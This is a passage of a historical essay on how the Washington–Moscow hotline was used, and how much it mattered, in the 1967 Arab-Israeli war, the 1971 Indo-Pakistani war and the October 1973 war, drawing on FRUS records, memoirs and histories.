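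Johnson's reply fits Thompson's version better. In *183. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, sent at 8:23 p.m., Johnson told Kosygin that their ambassadors had agreed on a very short resolution and that the Security Council had just adopted it unanimously. Thompson said the message was meant to secure the ceasefire, and there would have been little need for that if Kosygin had just accepted it. In Thompson's version, Kosygin was still negotiating a question that his ambassador had already settled.

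Simon and Simon conclude that a fast line between leaders is much less useful when their diplomats cannot keep up. They also consider the hotline a poor way to negotiate because each proposal has to wait for a written answer. The times from 7 June support the second point, as people took far longer to handle the messages than the machines took to send them. Kosygin's message that day, on making the ceasefire effective, took five minutes to arrive, and Johnson had it in translation at 8:34 a.m. Rusk's draft answer is marked 10:10. Johnson, Rostow and McGeorge Bundy, who was helping to manage the crisis, then revised it, and it left at 11:18.

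### The *Liberty*

Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast on 8 June. (Simon and Simon refer to her sinking, but she stayed afloat.) The Sixth Fleet sent carrier aircraft towards her. Two days earlier Egypt had accused aircraft from these carriers of bombing it, and Soviet ships were still watching the carriers. An observer unaware of the attack would have seen American warplanes heading towards the fighting.

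Kosygin had already sent a message over the hotline at 9:48, complaining that Israel was still fighting two days after the Security Council's resolution. According to an archived copy of the FRUS documents headed *206. Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet (Martin)*, the message took 27 minutes to come through, unusually long for the line, and Johnson did not see it until 10:31. Johnson's message about the *Liberty*, timed at 11:00, was his first of the war that was not a reply to Moscow. He told Kosygin that Israel had torpedoed the ship, that American aircraft were on their way, and that their "sole purpose" was to investigate.

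At 10:40 the fleet's commander had already ordered the carriers to "Recall all strikes", which suggests the pilots had left ready to fight. A chronology published by the Jewish Virtual Library puts the recall later, at 11:25. Whichever time is right, the aircraft turned back and Johnson's assurance proved true.

Kosygin passed the information to Nasser at once and told Johnson he had done so. An American official mentioned the reply in a telephone call to the Soviet embassy at 12:45, so the exchange had taken less than two hours. Johnson sent his thanks. He also answered the morning's complaint about the ceasefire in a separate message, bringing the day's total to five messages.

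Thompson thought this was exactly the right use of the hotline, to stop a misunderstanding from leading to war, and said that it had made a big impression on the Russians. His is an American view, but it is supported by the fact that Kosygin reported back that day, whereas on 6 June he had kept the results of his enquiry to himself.

We can be less sure that the message prevented a clash. The State Department telephoned the Soviet chargé with the same news at 11:01, and the embassy in Moscow was also informing the foreign ministry, so Kosygin would have found out anyway. Simon and Simon write that he heard of it first over the hotline, so the line gave him the explanation sooner, from Johnson himself, and in time to pass it on to Egypt. We do not know what Soviet or Egyptian commanders would have done if the explanation had arrived later.

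The *Liberty* exchange was private, but the leaders' use of the hotline became public. On 7 June the White House had declined to tell reporters whether the line was active. The Soviets then disclosed that it was, apparently to reassure their allies and the public. The Americans confirmed this without complaint but refused to discuss the number or content of the messages.

### The threat of 10 June

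The hotline carried no messages on 9 June, even though Israel invaded the Golan Heights that day and Syria was the ally Moscow cared about most. That evening, the Soviet Union and its allies publicly declared that they would do everything necessary to help the Arab countries if Israel did not withdraw. The next morning, Moscow broke off diplomatic relations with Israel. Kosygin sent the most dangerous message of the war about two hours later, at 8:48 a.m. Washington time.

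Kosygin wrote that a "very crucial moment" had come. If Israel did not stop within the next few hours, the Soviet Union would make an independent decision, which might bring the superpowers into a clash and lead to a "grave catastrophe". It would take whatever steps were necessary, "including military". Thompson checked the Russian text and confirmed that it contained those last two words. Kosygin also asked for Johnson's views.

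An early public account, published in *Reader's Digest* in July 1968 and based on interviews with participants, went further. According to JTA's *'Reader's Digest' Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* (1968), the article said Moscow had indicated that it was prepared to risk nuclear war. The quoted threat does not mention nuclear weapons, though anyone reading it in the Situation Room would almost certainly have thought of them. The article also said the leaders had used the hotline five times, which matches the number of days on which the line carried messages but not the number of messages.

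In *244. Memorandum for the Record*, Saunders recorded what CIA director Richard Helms remembered of the meeting. For the first couple of hours, people spoke in the lowest voices Helms had ever heard at a meeting of that kind. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach left early to call in the Israeli ambassador and press for a ceasefire. Helms tried to find out what was happening in Syria, partly through friendly governments that still had missions in Damascus. Most people at the meeting suspected that the Soviet complaint was accurate and that Israel was still advancing.

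They also argued about tone, because the Russians might be testing them and a polite answer might look like backing down. Johnson still chose a calm reply with no counter-threat. It left at 9:39, 51 minutes after Kosygin's message. He wrote that the United States was pressing Israel, that Israel appeared to be complying, and that Washington had no means of reaching the Syrian government and would like Moscow's help.

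According to the transmission log in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, Kosygin sent his answer at 9:44, five minutes later. If those times are right, he and his translators must have been standing by the machine. He rejected Johnson's information and wrote that Israel was advancing towards Damascus and that action could not wait. He did not repeat the military threat.

In his next message, at 10:58, Johnson reported that Israel had accepted whatever ceasefire arrangements the UN's representative on the spot proposed, and asked Kosygin to confirm that he had used his influence with the Syrians. At 11:31 Kosygin replied that his government had just been in touch with Damascus. Johnson sent the last message at 11:58, saying he hoped they could work together for a lasting peace. The six messages had taken three hours and ten minutes.

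### What ended the crisis

The tension eased mostly because Israel halted. Kosygin wanted Israel to stop, and he became friendlier once it did. Johnson's assurances had not been enough. At 9:44 Kosygin flatly disbelieved them because the Soviets had their own reports from Damascus. According to Thompson, tension in Washington eased because the televised session of the Security Council showed that Israel regarded the ceasefire as in effect. Bundy included that news in Johnson's second message, so the hotline relayed information that was already public on television.

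The Soviet ultimatum may have worked much as Kosygin hoped, by getting the United States to press Israel to stop. Katzenbach left to put pressure on Israel that morning, soon after the threat arrived. It is hard to judge how much this last push mattered, because the Americans had been urging a ceasefire for days and Israel was close to its objectives. Israel had taken the Golan Heights, and Johnson told Kosygin that it had no intention of occupying Damascus. But it could have gone on, and some American officials wondered afterwards whether they should have let it.

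American restraint could not make Israel stop, but it kept the quarrel from growing until Israel did. Simon and Simon, who call the ultimatum reckless, credit the outcome mainly to the level-headed American response. The hotline helped Johnson respond that way because he could answer within the hour and keep Kosygin writing. But it had also brought him the ultimatum, with a deadline of a few hours and no ambassador present to question about it.

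Some historians, including Michael Bar-Zohar and Michael Oren, give the credit to the Sixth Fleet. While Johnson was out of the room, McNamara asked whether the fleet should turn towards the eastern Mediterranean. Thompson and Helms agreed that it should, and Helms pointed out that the Soviet submarines following it would report the change to Moscow immediately. Johnson approved the move when he returned, and McNamara gave the order over a secure telephone. Kosygin would thus read the calm message sent over the hotline and learn of the warning from his own navy.

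Ginor and Remez reply that the operational orders went out too late to influence the Soviets, and the documents mostly support them. In FRUS, the written order confirming McNamara's telephoned instructions falls between the messages of 10:58 and 11:31. Kosygin had already stopped threatening force at 9:44. For the fleet's movement to explain that change, the ships would have had to turn after McNamara's call, and the submarines would have had to report it to the Kremlin, all in well under an hour. The movement could have affected Kosygin's last message, but the fighting was dying down by then. It is better evidence of how the Americans meant to signal resolve than of why the Soviets acted as they did.

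Moscow broke off diplomatic relations with Israel before it threatened military action. This timing also rules out the explanation, given in several histories, that hard-liners in the Politburo gave up military intervention in return for the break.

Moscow instructed Boris Sedov, a KGB officer in Washington, to sound out Raymond Garthoff of the State Department about the consequences of a Soviet intervention. The two met for lunch on 10 June, after the leaders had finished exchanging messages. Simon and Simon see a hazard in this delay, because if the morning's exchange had turned hostile, Kosygin would have had to decide without the information he had sent for. The slow channel had also been late on 6 June, when Moscow lost a clause in a resolution as a result, but the stakes were higher on 10 June.

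### Kosygin and Johnson at Glassboro

Two weeks after the war, Johnson and Kosygin met in Glassboro, New Jersey, from 23 to 25 June, and the hotline came up repeatedly. Johnson praised Kosygin for writing first and said that they had "managed to alleviate the situation". He also proposed a summit every year. Kosygin refused, saying that Johnson could use the hotline at any time, whether or not there was a crisis.

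Simon and Simon take this answer as a sign that Moscow regarded the line as just one diplomatic tool among many. Kosygin's conduct during the war gives this reading some support, since he had used the line to bargain and threaten as well as to inform. The remark itself is weaker evidence, because he was declining an invitation and had to offer something in its place. There is no record that he and Johnson ever wrote to each other over the hotline again.

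## Did the hotline matter in the Indo-Pakistani war of 1971?

The leaders are next known to have used the hotline four and a half years later, on 12 December 1971, when Richard Nixon wrote to Brezhnev about the war between India and Pakistan. A short Soviet reply came the next morning. The exchange probably made little difference to the war. Before Nixon sent his message, Moscow had already passed on the assurance he most wanted, and it sent its full answer through another channel.

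### The war and what Washington feared

In 1971 Pakistan had two parts, West and East, separated by about a thousand miles of India. Its army, made up mostly of West Pakistanis, tried to crush a Bengali autonomy movement in the East, and millions of refugees fled to India. The Office of the Historian dates India's invasion of East Pakistan to 22 November and Pakistan's attack on India to 3 December. India had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in August, while Pakistan was an American ally and had been Washington's go-between with China.

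Nixon and Kissinger, his national security adviser, accepted that East Pakistan was lost but feared for West Pakistan. Kissinger's 1979 memoir, *White House Years*, describes an intelligence report of about 7 December on the plans of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi. She would reportedly refuse a ceasefire until East Pakistan was free, then take the Pakistani part of Kashmir and fight until Pakistan's army and air force were destroyed.

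Washington wanted Moscow to hold India back. *Note From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff* proposed demanding a guarantee against the break-up of Pakistan, a ceasefire with withdrawal, and convincing evidence that the Soviets were restraining India. Haig added by hand that the terms would have to be softer "in recognition of our weak position". By 10 December Kissinger no longer insisted that Indian troops leave before a ceasefire. He had also told the Pakistanis to tie any ceasefire in the East to one in the West, according to the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*.

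### The two hotline messages

On the evening of 11 December Kissinger telephoned Yuli Vorontsov, who was running the Soviet embassy while Dobrynin was on leave. Kissinger warned him that the United States would act alone unless Moscow answered by morning. Nixon, Kissinger and Haig met in the Oval Office early the next day and decided to use the hotline. Nobody from the State or Defense Departments was there, according to the extracts from Kissinger's memoir in Time. On the White House tape, Nixon explains the plan by saying, "Basically all we are doing is asking for a reply."

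Vorontsov telephoned with an interim answer at 10:05, about an hour after Kissinger's deadline but before the message left. The Soviet leaders reported that India had no intention of taking military action against West Pakistan, and said they would soon answer Nixon's other points. Nixon and Kissinger revised the message and still sent it, at 11:30.

In his hotline message, *Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon acknowledged the interim answer but complained that the Indian assurances "still lack any concreteness". He wrote that he had waited 72 hours and had now started moves in the UN Security Council that he could not reverse. He stood by his letter of 10 December, which had proposed a joint appeal for a ceasefire. He warned that time was short and asked Brezhnev to continue consultations "through established confidential channels", meaning the back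 channel through Vorontsov rather than the hotline.

In his memoir, Kissinger says that he and Haig drafted the message. The tapes show that Nixon outlined it and then helped to revise it. Both accounts can be true if Kissinger and Haig turned Nixon's outline into a text.

Kissinger telephoned Vorontsov at 11:45 to tell him about the message. He called again at 12:30 to say that Nixon wanted a settlement without winners or losers and did not wish to humiliate anyone. Nixon thus put pressure on Moscow over the hotline and had Kissinger offer reassurance by telephone, whereas in June 1967 Johnson had kept his hotline messages calm and used the Sixth Fleet to warn Moscow.

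The Soviet reply arrived at 5 a.m. on 13 December. In the Office of the Historian's three-sentence text, *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, Moscow said it was still clarifying the circumstances in India and would report the results. Haig forwarded the message to Kissinger, who was in the Azores with Nixon to meet the French president, and commented, "Obviously we are still in a holding pattern."

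The Soviet reply mentions the "direct communications link" only as the route of Nixon's message. The evidence that the reply also went over the hotline is a note by the FRUS editors, who call it a hotline message. If they are right, Washington and Moscow exchanged two hotline messages during the war, and the minimum total for the whole period rises from 38 to 39.

The timeline sets both messages beside the other contacts. Times are Washington time, eight hours behind Moscow that December.

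| Date and time | Route | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December, 4 p.m. | Back channel | Kissinger warns Vorontsov that relations are at a "watershed" |
| 9 December, 4 p.m. | Meeting | Nixon warns Vladimir Matskevich, the visiting Soviet agriculture minister, of a possible confrontation |
| 10 December | Back channel | Kissinger presents new terms to Vorontsov; Nixon writes to Brezhnev |
| 11 December, evening | Telephone | Kissinger demands an answer by morning |
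| 12 December, 10:05 a.m. | Telephone | Vorontsov reads out the interim Soviet answer |
| **12 December, 11:30 a.m.** | **Hotline** | **Nixon writes to Brezhnev** |
| 12 December, 7:40 p.m. | Telephone | Haig tells Vorontsov that the American fleet will wait 24 hours before entering the Bay of Bengal |
| **13 December, 5 a.m.** | **Hotline** | **Moscow replies that it is still consulting India** |
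| 14 December, 3 a.m. | Back channel | Vorontsov delivers the full Soviet answer |
| 14 December, 6 p.m. | Back channel | Vorontsov agrees that India must respect the existing borders in the West |
| 15 December | Back channel | Vorontsov guarantees that India will not attack in the West or in Kashmir; the American carrier group passes the Strait of Malacca |
| 16 December | Public announcement | Pakistani forces surrender in Dacca, the capital of the East; India offers a ceasefire in the West |
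| 17 December | Public announcement | Pakistan accepts |

### The danger Nixon did not mention

The greatest risk of a superpower clash that morning came from a guess by Nixon and two aides that China was about to send troops to help Pakistan. They based it on a request from Chinese diplomats for an urgent meeting. If China did send troops, the Soviet Union might attack China. Nixon asked what the United States would do in that case: "Start lobbing nuclear weapons?" The three men agreed that if China moved against India, they would tell Moscow that a war with China was unacceptable.

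The tapes place the Chinese request in a meeting that ended at 9:42, before the hotline message was sent, although the extracts in Time place it just after. Nixon therefore knew of the request when he approved the final text, but he wrote nothing in it about China.

Haig met the Chinese representative in New York that afternoon and learned that Beijing wanted a ceasefire and had no plans to fight. Nixon had been hoping for some Chinese movement towards the border. According to the Office of the Historian, he told Kissinger on 8 December that even a small one would frighten India. The National Security Archive notes that Moscow had given its assurance about West Pakistan before Washington learned that China would stay out. The hotline could not have corrected the mistake, because the people who knew China's intentions were in Beijing.

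### Slower than the embassy

Kissinger conceded in his memoir that the hotline was slower than the Soviet embassy's own communications. He used it because, in the words Time printed, "it conferred a sense of urgency and might speed up Soviet decisions". The teleprinters could send Nixon's message of about 150 words in under three minutes, so any delay probably came from translation and handling at the two ends, as in 1967. Simon and Simon write that, with one exception, leaders used the hotline when both governments had faster channels available.

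Kissinger's call at 11:45 to announce the message also suggests that he chose the hotline as a signal. He would hardly have needed to announce the message if he had only wanted to deliver its contents.

There is little sign that using the hotline made Moscow reply faster. The hotline reply took seventeen and a half hours, although that included a night in Moscow, and the embassy route was about as quick two days later. Kissinger finished a meeting with Vorontsov at 7 p.m. on 14 December, and by 1:20 the next afternoon Vorontsov had Moscow's reaction, again that it was consulting the Indians. Moscow seems to have needed most of a day to produce a holding answer by either route.

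The full Soviet answer came almost 40 hours after Nixon's message left. On 14 December, Kissinger told Haig from the Azores that the Soviets must "stop stalling" (*Telegram From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*). Haig complained to Vorontsov that afternoon about the delay since Sunday, and Kissinger repeated the complaint in the evening. Simon and Simon argued in 2004 that leaders used the hotline to gain time as well as to save it. The Soviet reply of 13 December fits this argument because it acknowledged Nixon's message without telling him anything new.

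Vorontsov blamed the delay on Washington. He told Kissinger that the Americans had changed their proposals and dropped the reference to a political settlement in the East. The FRUS editors think he meant the hotline message. But Nixon had reaffirmed his 10 December letter in that message, so the complaint fits the American moves in the Security Council better.

### Why India stopped

Kissinger believed the pressure had worked. When he told Nixon of India's ceasefire offer on 16 December, he said "We have made it" and credited the Soviet Union with pressing India. The next day he told Nixon that "we scared the pants off the Russians".

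His claim holds only if India meant to attack. The evidence for that is the report of about 7 December and others like it, which he told Nixon made the Indian plan "unmistakably clear". On 15 December he also passed on a report that India had flown a reserve division from the Calcutta area to the western front. India had also at first refused to disclaim territorial aims unless Pakistan did the same.

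*Playing at War*, an article in the Indian magazine Open, disputes that India was seriously trying to break up West Pakistan. Kissinger had briefed Nixon that the Indians seemed "essentially on the defensive" there. The CIA estimated that India's airborne division would need five or six days to reach the western front, and the Soviet Union could not have stalled a ceasefire at the UN long enough for a wider redeployment. Gandhi wrote to Nixon on 15 December that India wanted no territory in West Pakistan. She had an interest in reassuring an angry president, but the fighting was consistent with her claim. Nixon's briefing the next day reported no important new gains by either side in the West.

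The article also notes that the most sensitive wartime records are still secret. Based on the public records, an attempt to seize Pakistani Kashmir seems more plausible than a plan to destroy West Pakistan, which looks doubtful.

The evidence of Soviet restraint is weakest on Kashmir. On 13 December, the day of the hotline reply, the Soviet ambassador in Delhi, Nikolai Pegov, reportedly said that India did not need an offensive in the West. He reportedly added that if India ignored this advice and took Pakistani Kashmir, it should do so quickly, and that the Soviet Union "would not interfere". Two days later, Vorontsov guaranteed Kissinger that India would not attack Kashmir. Kissinger's own record of the meeting is clear on this, yet that evening he told Nixon that the Soviet promise did not cover Kashmir.

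Moscow may have hardened its position between those two days, or Pegov may have been speaking imprecisely. If Moscow's position did change, the later American pressure is a better explanation than Nixon's hotline message, which did not mention Kashmir.

Moscow clearly wanted a quick end to the fighting in the East. Kuznetsov, the deputy foreign minister who had dealt with the American embassy in June 1967, was in Delhi. According to an Indian official quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Central Intelligence Agency Information Cable TDCS–315/07612–71*, he told the Indians that opposing a ceasefire in the Security Council was becoming untenable, and urged them to take the East as fast as possible while Soviet vetoes were still blocking one. India offered to stop fighting in the West on the day Dacca surrendered, which is consistent with following that advice.

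A ceasefire would also have suited India without any advice. India had won what it was fighting for, and the General Assembly had voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and withdrawal. Washington's last direct threat came too late to affect the ceasefire offer. On the morning of 16 December, Nixon ordered the State Department to warn the Indian ambassador of "the most drastic consequences" if the fighting went on. News of the offer arrived before the warning was delivered, so the official who met the ambassador asked him to confirm the offer instead.

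The simplest explanation is that India stopped because it had won in the East and could not count on Soviet diplomatic support for much longer. American pressure helped make that support harder for Moscow to sustain and may have discouraged an Indian move on Kashmir, but the evidence does not establish that it saved West Pakistan.

### The hotline's share of the pressure

Even if the campaign influenced Moscow, most of it went through other channels than the hotline. By 10 December Vorontsov was telling Kissinger that Moscow had understood Nixon "loud and clear", according to a transcript published by Outlook India (2021). Kissinger was reporting this to Nixon, whom he wanted to please, but Moscow's actions support his account, since Kuznetsov was on his way to India before Nixon decided to use the hotline.

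Soviet complaints are a better guide to what bothered Moscow. The full answer of 14 December, printed as a second *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, objects to "demonstrative movements of naval forces". That evening Vorontsov protested about remarks to reporters, in which Kissinger had suggested that Nixon might reconsider his planned visit to Moscow. He asked for help in limiting the damage. Neither complaint concerned the hotline. (The naval threat had its limits too. Pegov reportedly told the Indians that the Soviet fleet would not let the Americans intervene, and the carrier group was due at the edge of the Bay of Bengal only on the evening before Dacca fell.)

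One line in the full answer seems to respond to Nixon's hotline message. He had called the Indian assurances insufficiently concrete, and the Soviet leaders answered that there was "no lack of clarity" about India's intentions. They also cited "firm assurances" that India had no plans to seize West Pakistani territory, whereas the interim answer had mentioned only military action. The hotline message may have prompted that addition. Haig still found the wording vague, and he and Kissinger had to clarify its meaning with Vorontsov in person.

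The Americans also used the hotline message in their diplomacy with China. In a *Message From the Government of the United States* dated 17 December, they told the Chinese what they had done about the war since Haig's meeting in New York, listing first their use of the hotline to call for an urgent end to the fighting.

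## What part did the hotline play in the October 1973 war?

Nixon and Brezhnev used the hotline twice in October 1973. They used it on the 23rd, when a ceasefire between Israel and its Arab neighbours broke down, and again on the night of the 26th, after the crisis had eased. Between those dates, the Soviet Union warned that it might act alone in Egypt, and the United States put its forces on alert around the world. The Soviet warning, the American reply and the letter in which Brezhnev settled for observers all went through Dobrynin's embassy in Washington rather than over the hotline.

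### Seventeen days without the hotline

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur. Moscow had advised against the war because it expected its allies to lose and wanted to protect détente, the recent easing of tension with Washington. By mid-October Israel was winning, and Moscow wanted a ceasefire much more urgently than Washington did.

Simon and Simon think the leaders did without the hotline at first because they trusted each other. They had exchanged 55 messages and held two summits before the war. A more practical reason may be enough to explain it: Kissinger, now Secretary of State as well as national security adviser, was constantly on the telephone with Dobrynin. Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* says that on the first day of the war he had already given Moscow's reply to Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's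 deputy, when Kissinger returned from New York and called to hear it again.

The channels are harder to label because Kissinger was both secretary of state and national security adviser. Anything Dobrynin gave him therefore reached the head of the State Department and the White House at once. Simon and Simon count these messages as ordinary diplomatic traffic, as does the table below. The FRUS editors use "backchannel" for Kissinger's confidential correspondence with Hafez Ismail, the national security adviser to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat.

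Kissinger writes in his memoirs that, just before the fighting started, he suggested that Dobrynin use the hotline to contact Moscow and show that he had nothing to hide. Dobrynin telephoned through the White House switchboard instead. Simon and Simon interpret this as respect for the rule that the hotline was reserved for the leaders.

Times in the table are Washington time, seven hours behind Moscow.

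| Date and time | Channel | What was sent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Ordinary | Nixon asks Brezhnev to restrain Egypt; Brezhnev replies that he wants peace |
| 7, 8 and 10 October | Ordinary | Brezhnev reports on his contacts with the Arab states; on the 10th he offers not to veto a joint ceasefire resolution |
| 13 October | Ordinary | Brezhnev and Nixon exchange messages through Dobrynin and Kissinger |
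| 17 October | Ordinary | Brezhnev asks for "a more weighed approach" |
| 20 October | Ordinary | Brezhnev accepts that Kissinger, now in Moscow, speaks for Nixon |
| **23 October, 12:36 p.m.** | **Hotline** | **Brezhnev protests that Israel has broken the ceasefire** |
| **23 October, 1:10 p.m.** | **Hotline** | **Nixon promises to insist that Israel respect it** |
| **23 October, other times** | **Hotline** | **Three more messages, including Nixon's consent to a second UN resolution** |
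| 24 October, before 1 p.m. | Ordinary | Dobrynin reads Kissinger a new protest from Brezhnev by telephone |
| 24 October, 1 p.m. | Ordinary | Nixon's answer reaches the Soviet embassy |
| 24 October, 10 p.m. | Ordinary | Brezhnev proposes a joint force and warns of unilateral steps |
| 24 October, 11:55 p.m. | Back channel | A message in Nixon's name urges Sadat to withdraw his invitation to Soviet troops |
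| 25 October, 5:40 a.m. | Ordinary | Nixon's answer to the warning reaches the Soviet embassy |
| 25 October, later | Ordinary | Brezhnev agrees to joint observers |
| 26 October, 8:04 p.m. | Ordinary | Haig reassures Dobrynin by telephone about Nixon's press conference |
| **26 October, from about 9 p.m.** | **Hotline** | **Brezhnev complains about the alert and asks for joint action** |
| **27 October, 1 a.m.** | **Hotline** | **Nixon answers point by point** |
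| **27 October, 8:55 a.m.** | **Hotline, probably** | **Nixon reports that Israel is letting supplies through** |
| 28 October | Ordinary | Brezhnev writes of a "crisis of confidence" |

The count of eight hotline messages includes the last American one, which the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* titles only "Message". It almost certainly went over the hotline, because Scowcroft sent Dobrynin a copy afterwards, which would have been pointless if the message had gone through his embassy.

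### The broken ceasefire

Brezhnev and Kissinger agreed on the text of a ceasefire resolution in Moscow on 21 October, and the Security Council adopted it the next day. Kissinger then visited Israel, where, according to the National Security Archive, he gave the Israelis a "virtual green light" to violate the ceasefire. Israeli forces on the western side of the Suez Canal kept advancing and cut off Egypt's Third Army on the eastern side.

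In *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, the first hotline message of the war, Brezhnev called this "treachery" by Israel and said the reason it had been allowed was "more obvious to you". He vouched for the Arabs, proposed that the two governments jointly take "the most decisive measures", and asked for a speedy response. Nixon replied in 34 minutes that, as he understood it, the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire. He promised to insist that Israel respect it and asked Brezhnev to speak to Egypt.

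When Brezhnev reminded Nixon of his promise the next day, he described it as responsibility for making sure that Israel ceased fire. Simon and Simon overstate the promise when they write that Nixon took "full responsibility for Israeli actions". Their wording could also mean that he accepted blame for what Israel had already done, which would not fit with his remark about the Egyptians.

The exchange of 23 October is the best evidence that the hotline was useful in this war. Brezhnev quickly received a commitment in the president's name, and the two governments agreed on a second UN resolution that day, although Nixon had reservations about the wording. Simon and Simon believe that Brezhnev's doubts seemed to disappear.

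Israel went on fighting despite the commitment, and on the morning of 24 October Brezhnev complained that it was attacking only hours after Nixon's "very firm statement". Dobrynin read Brezhnev's message to Kissinger over the telephone, not the hotline, according to the State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation*. Kissinger replied immediately that Washington had threatened Israel with a complete review of relations, including supplies, and that Nixon had personally telephoned the Israeli ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, in the last five minutes.

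Haig, by now White House chief of staff, had made the call himself on Nixon's behalf. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he asked Haig to make such calls whenever he wanted to add weight to a message or avoid a confrontation with the Israeli cabinet. The formal answer to Brezhnev in Nixon's name reached the Soviet embassy at 1 p.m. and stated that Israel had stopped fighting, which was untrue.

### How the warning of 24 October travelled

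At 10 p.m. the White House received the most serious Soviet message of the war. Brezhnev, in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, proposed that the two countries urgently send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. If Nixon refused, Moscow would have "urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally". He wanted an "immediate and clear reply". (Some accounts date the letter to 25 October, because it was already early morning in Moscow.)

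Popular accounts often say this letter was sent over the hotline. Its place in the archive is not evidence either way, because the same file of Dobrynin–Kissinger papers also contains Brezhnev's hotline message of 26 October. The markings suggest the letter was not sent over the hotline. The American copies of Brezhnev's hotline messages of 23 and 26 October are both stamped "Top Secret; Sensitive; Specat", but the copy of the letter has no classification marking.

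The best evidence comes from Dobrynin, who delivered the letter. He writes in *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig* that it went to the president "via our Embassy" at 10 p.m. on 24 October, the same hour as on the American copy. He also complained to Haig that the White House had not used the direct line that night. He would hardly have made that complaint if Moscow had just sent its warning over the same line and received no answer on it.

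Brezhnev's letter was milder than Kosygin's hotline ultimatum of June 1967, because Brezhnev set no deadline and offered joint action first. Yet Washington reacted much more strongly in 1973. Kissinger later called the letter one of the most serious challenges a Soviet leader had ever made to an American president, and wrote that the reply had to shock Moscow into giving up the idea of acting alone.

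### The alert

Kissinger and Haig discussed the letter by telephone at 10:20 p.m. and agreed that Moscow was exploiting Watergate, the scandal that was destroying Nixon's presidency. Ten minutes later they and other senior officials met at the White House. Shortly after midnight, American strategic nuclear and conventional forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness.

Nobody told the Soviet embassy about the alert, and Dobrynin heard about it on the radio. He recalled that Kissinger and Scowcroft telephoned him almost every hour during the first half of the night, each time asking Moscow to do nothing until the president had replied, but never mentioned the alert. Nixon's reply, which reached the embassy at 5:40 a.m., almost eight hours after Brezhnev's letter, did not mention it either.

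Two days later he told Haig that a government facing a real threat would first have warned Moscow by letter, by telephone or over the direct line, "which precisely exists for such critical situations". He thought the Americans had manufactured a crisis for domestic reasons. Haig told him that not everyone around Nixon had wanted a dramatic public announcement. Both countries had raised their readiness before without publicity, and the people who needed to notice had noticed.

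Kissinger eventually conceded much of this, at least in private. According to Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* for 4 November, Kissinger called the alert a "significant mistake" made in haste and said it would have been better for the president to contact Brezhnev again through the usual channels or the "direct line".

We should not rely too heavily on that admission, because Kissinger was trying to repair relations and told Dobrynin what he wanted to hear. Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* for 27 October already describes the White House as quietly apologetic towards Moscow while letting the American public believe that Nixon's firmness had averted a crisis. Dobrynin's records are also not verbatim. He described his talk with Haig as businesslike and free of unnecessary emotion, but the National Security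 Archive, summarising the American transcript, calls it angry.

Even if Kissinger meant every word, the Americans chose not to warn the Soviets of the alert on the night of 24 October, although they had a working telephone line to the Soviet embassy. The hotline would have made a difference only if they had been willing to use it to tell Moscow about the alert. Dobrynin's complaint also applies to his own side, since Brezhnev could have used the hotline for his gravest letter but sent it by another route.

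### Nixon's own part

Nixon's role in that night's decisions is unclear, partly because the main witnesses had reputations to protect. In his memoirs, he wrote that he asked Kissinger and Haig to meet and plan a firm reaction because "we needed action, even the shock of a military alert". The Nixon Foundation (2014), which is not a neutral source, repeats this account. Kissinger also attributed the decision to Nixon when he told Dobrynin on 4 November that Brezhnev's nerves had proved stronger than the president's.

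On the night itself Kissinger talked about Nixon very differently. "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning President," he told Haig, and he described Nixon as "a cripple facing impeachment". Quandt (2023) writes that Nixon's collapsing political position distracted him and left Kissinger as the key American decision-maker. Nixon's memoirs do not really contradict this, since by his own account he asked for a meeting and left others to hold it.

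That meeting also approved the message to Sadat, which went out in Nixon's name. Other messages, such as Haig's call to Dinitz, were no more personal. Nixon's own wishes sometimes had no effect. On 14 October he unsuccessfully urged Kissinger to "offer something" to the Soviets. While Kissinger was in Moscow, Nixon told him to set up a joint superpower arrangement to enforce a peace settlement. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger was shocked and refused.

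We do not know who wrote the hotline messages or how closely Nixon read them. The published text of 27 October has a typed signature, as any teleprinter message would. Kissinger and his staff are the most likely authors, because his office kept a file of hotline traffic and his deputy handled the copies. Brezhnev knew that Kissinger spoke for the president in negotiations. In a letter that Dobrynin quotes in *Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, Brezhnev explicitly accepted this, while noting that Nixon's own letter on the subject had arrived after Kissinger did. But he seems to have treated the hotline messages as Nixon's personal word.

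The line was not very private either. Scowcroft sent Dobrynin copies of both American messages of 27 October. Dobrynin also knew what Brezhnev had sent the night before, and planned to use that message in an argument with Kissinger. So Kissinger and Dobrynin, whom a direct link between leaders might have bypassed, both had access to the correspondence.

Simon and Simon warn against excessive delegation in a nuclear crisis and suggest that Nixon, who trusted Brezhnev, would have read the letter of 24 October differently from Kissinger, who did not. On this view, the alert was avoidable. They may be right, but the only direct evidence of how Nixon read the letter is his memoir, where he calls it a scarcely veiled threat. He had a reason to write that, because otherwise he would have had to admit that his subordinates had alerted the nuclear forces while he was preoccupied with Watergate.

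### Did the hotline restore trust?

On the evening of 26 October Nixon held a press conference at which he compared the crisis with Cuba in 1962 and described Brezhnev's letter in general terms. Haig telephoned Dobrynin straight afterwards. The National Security Archive's *TELCON General Haig / Amb. Dobrynin* records the call at 8:04 p.m. and has Haig saying he had told the president that his remarks were "very much overdrawn".

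Brezhnev's second round of hotline messages began about an hour later. He asked Nixon to honour American promises of joint action, expressed surprise at the alert and objected to public pressure on the Soviet Union. He wrote that further delay would raise "the most serious doubt" about American motives.

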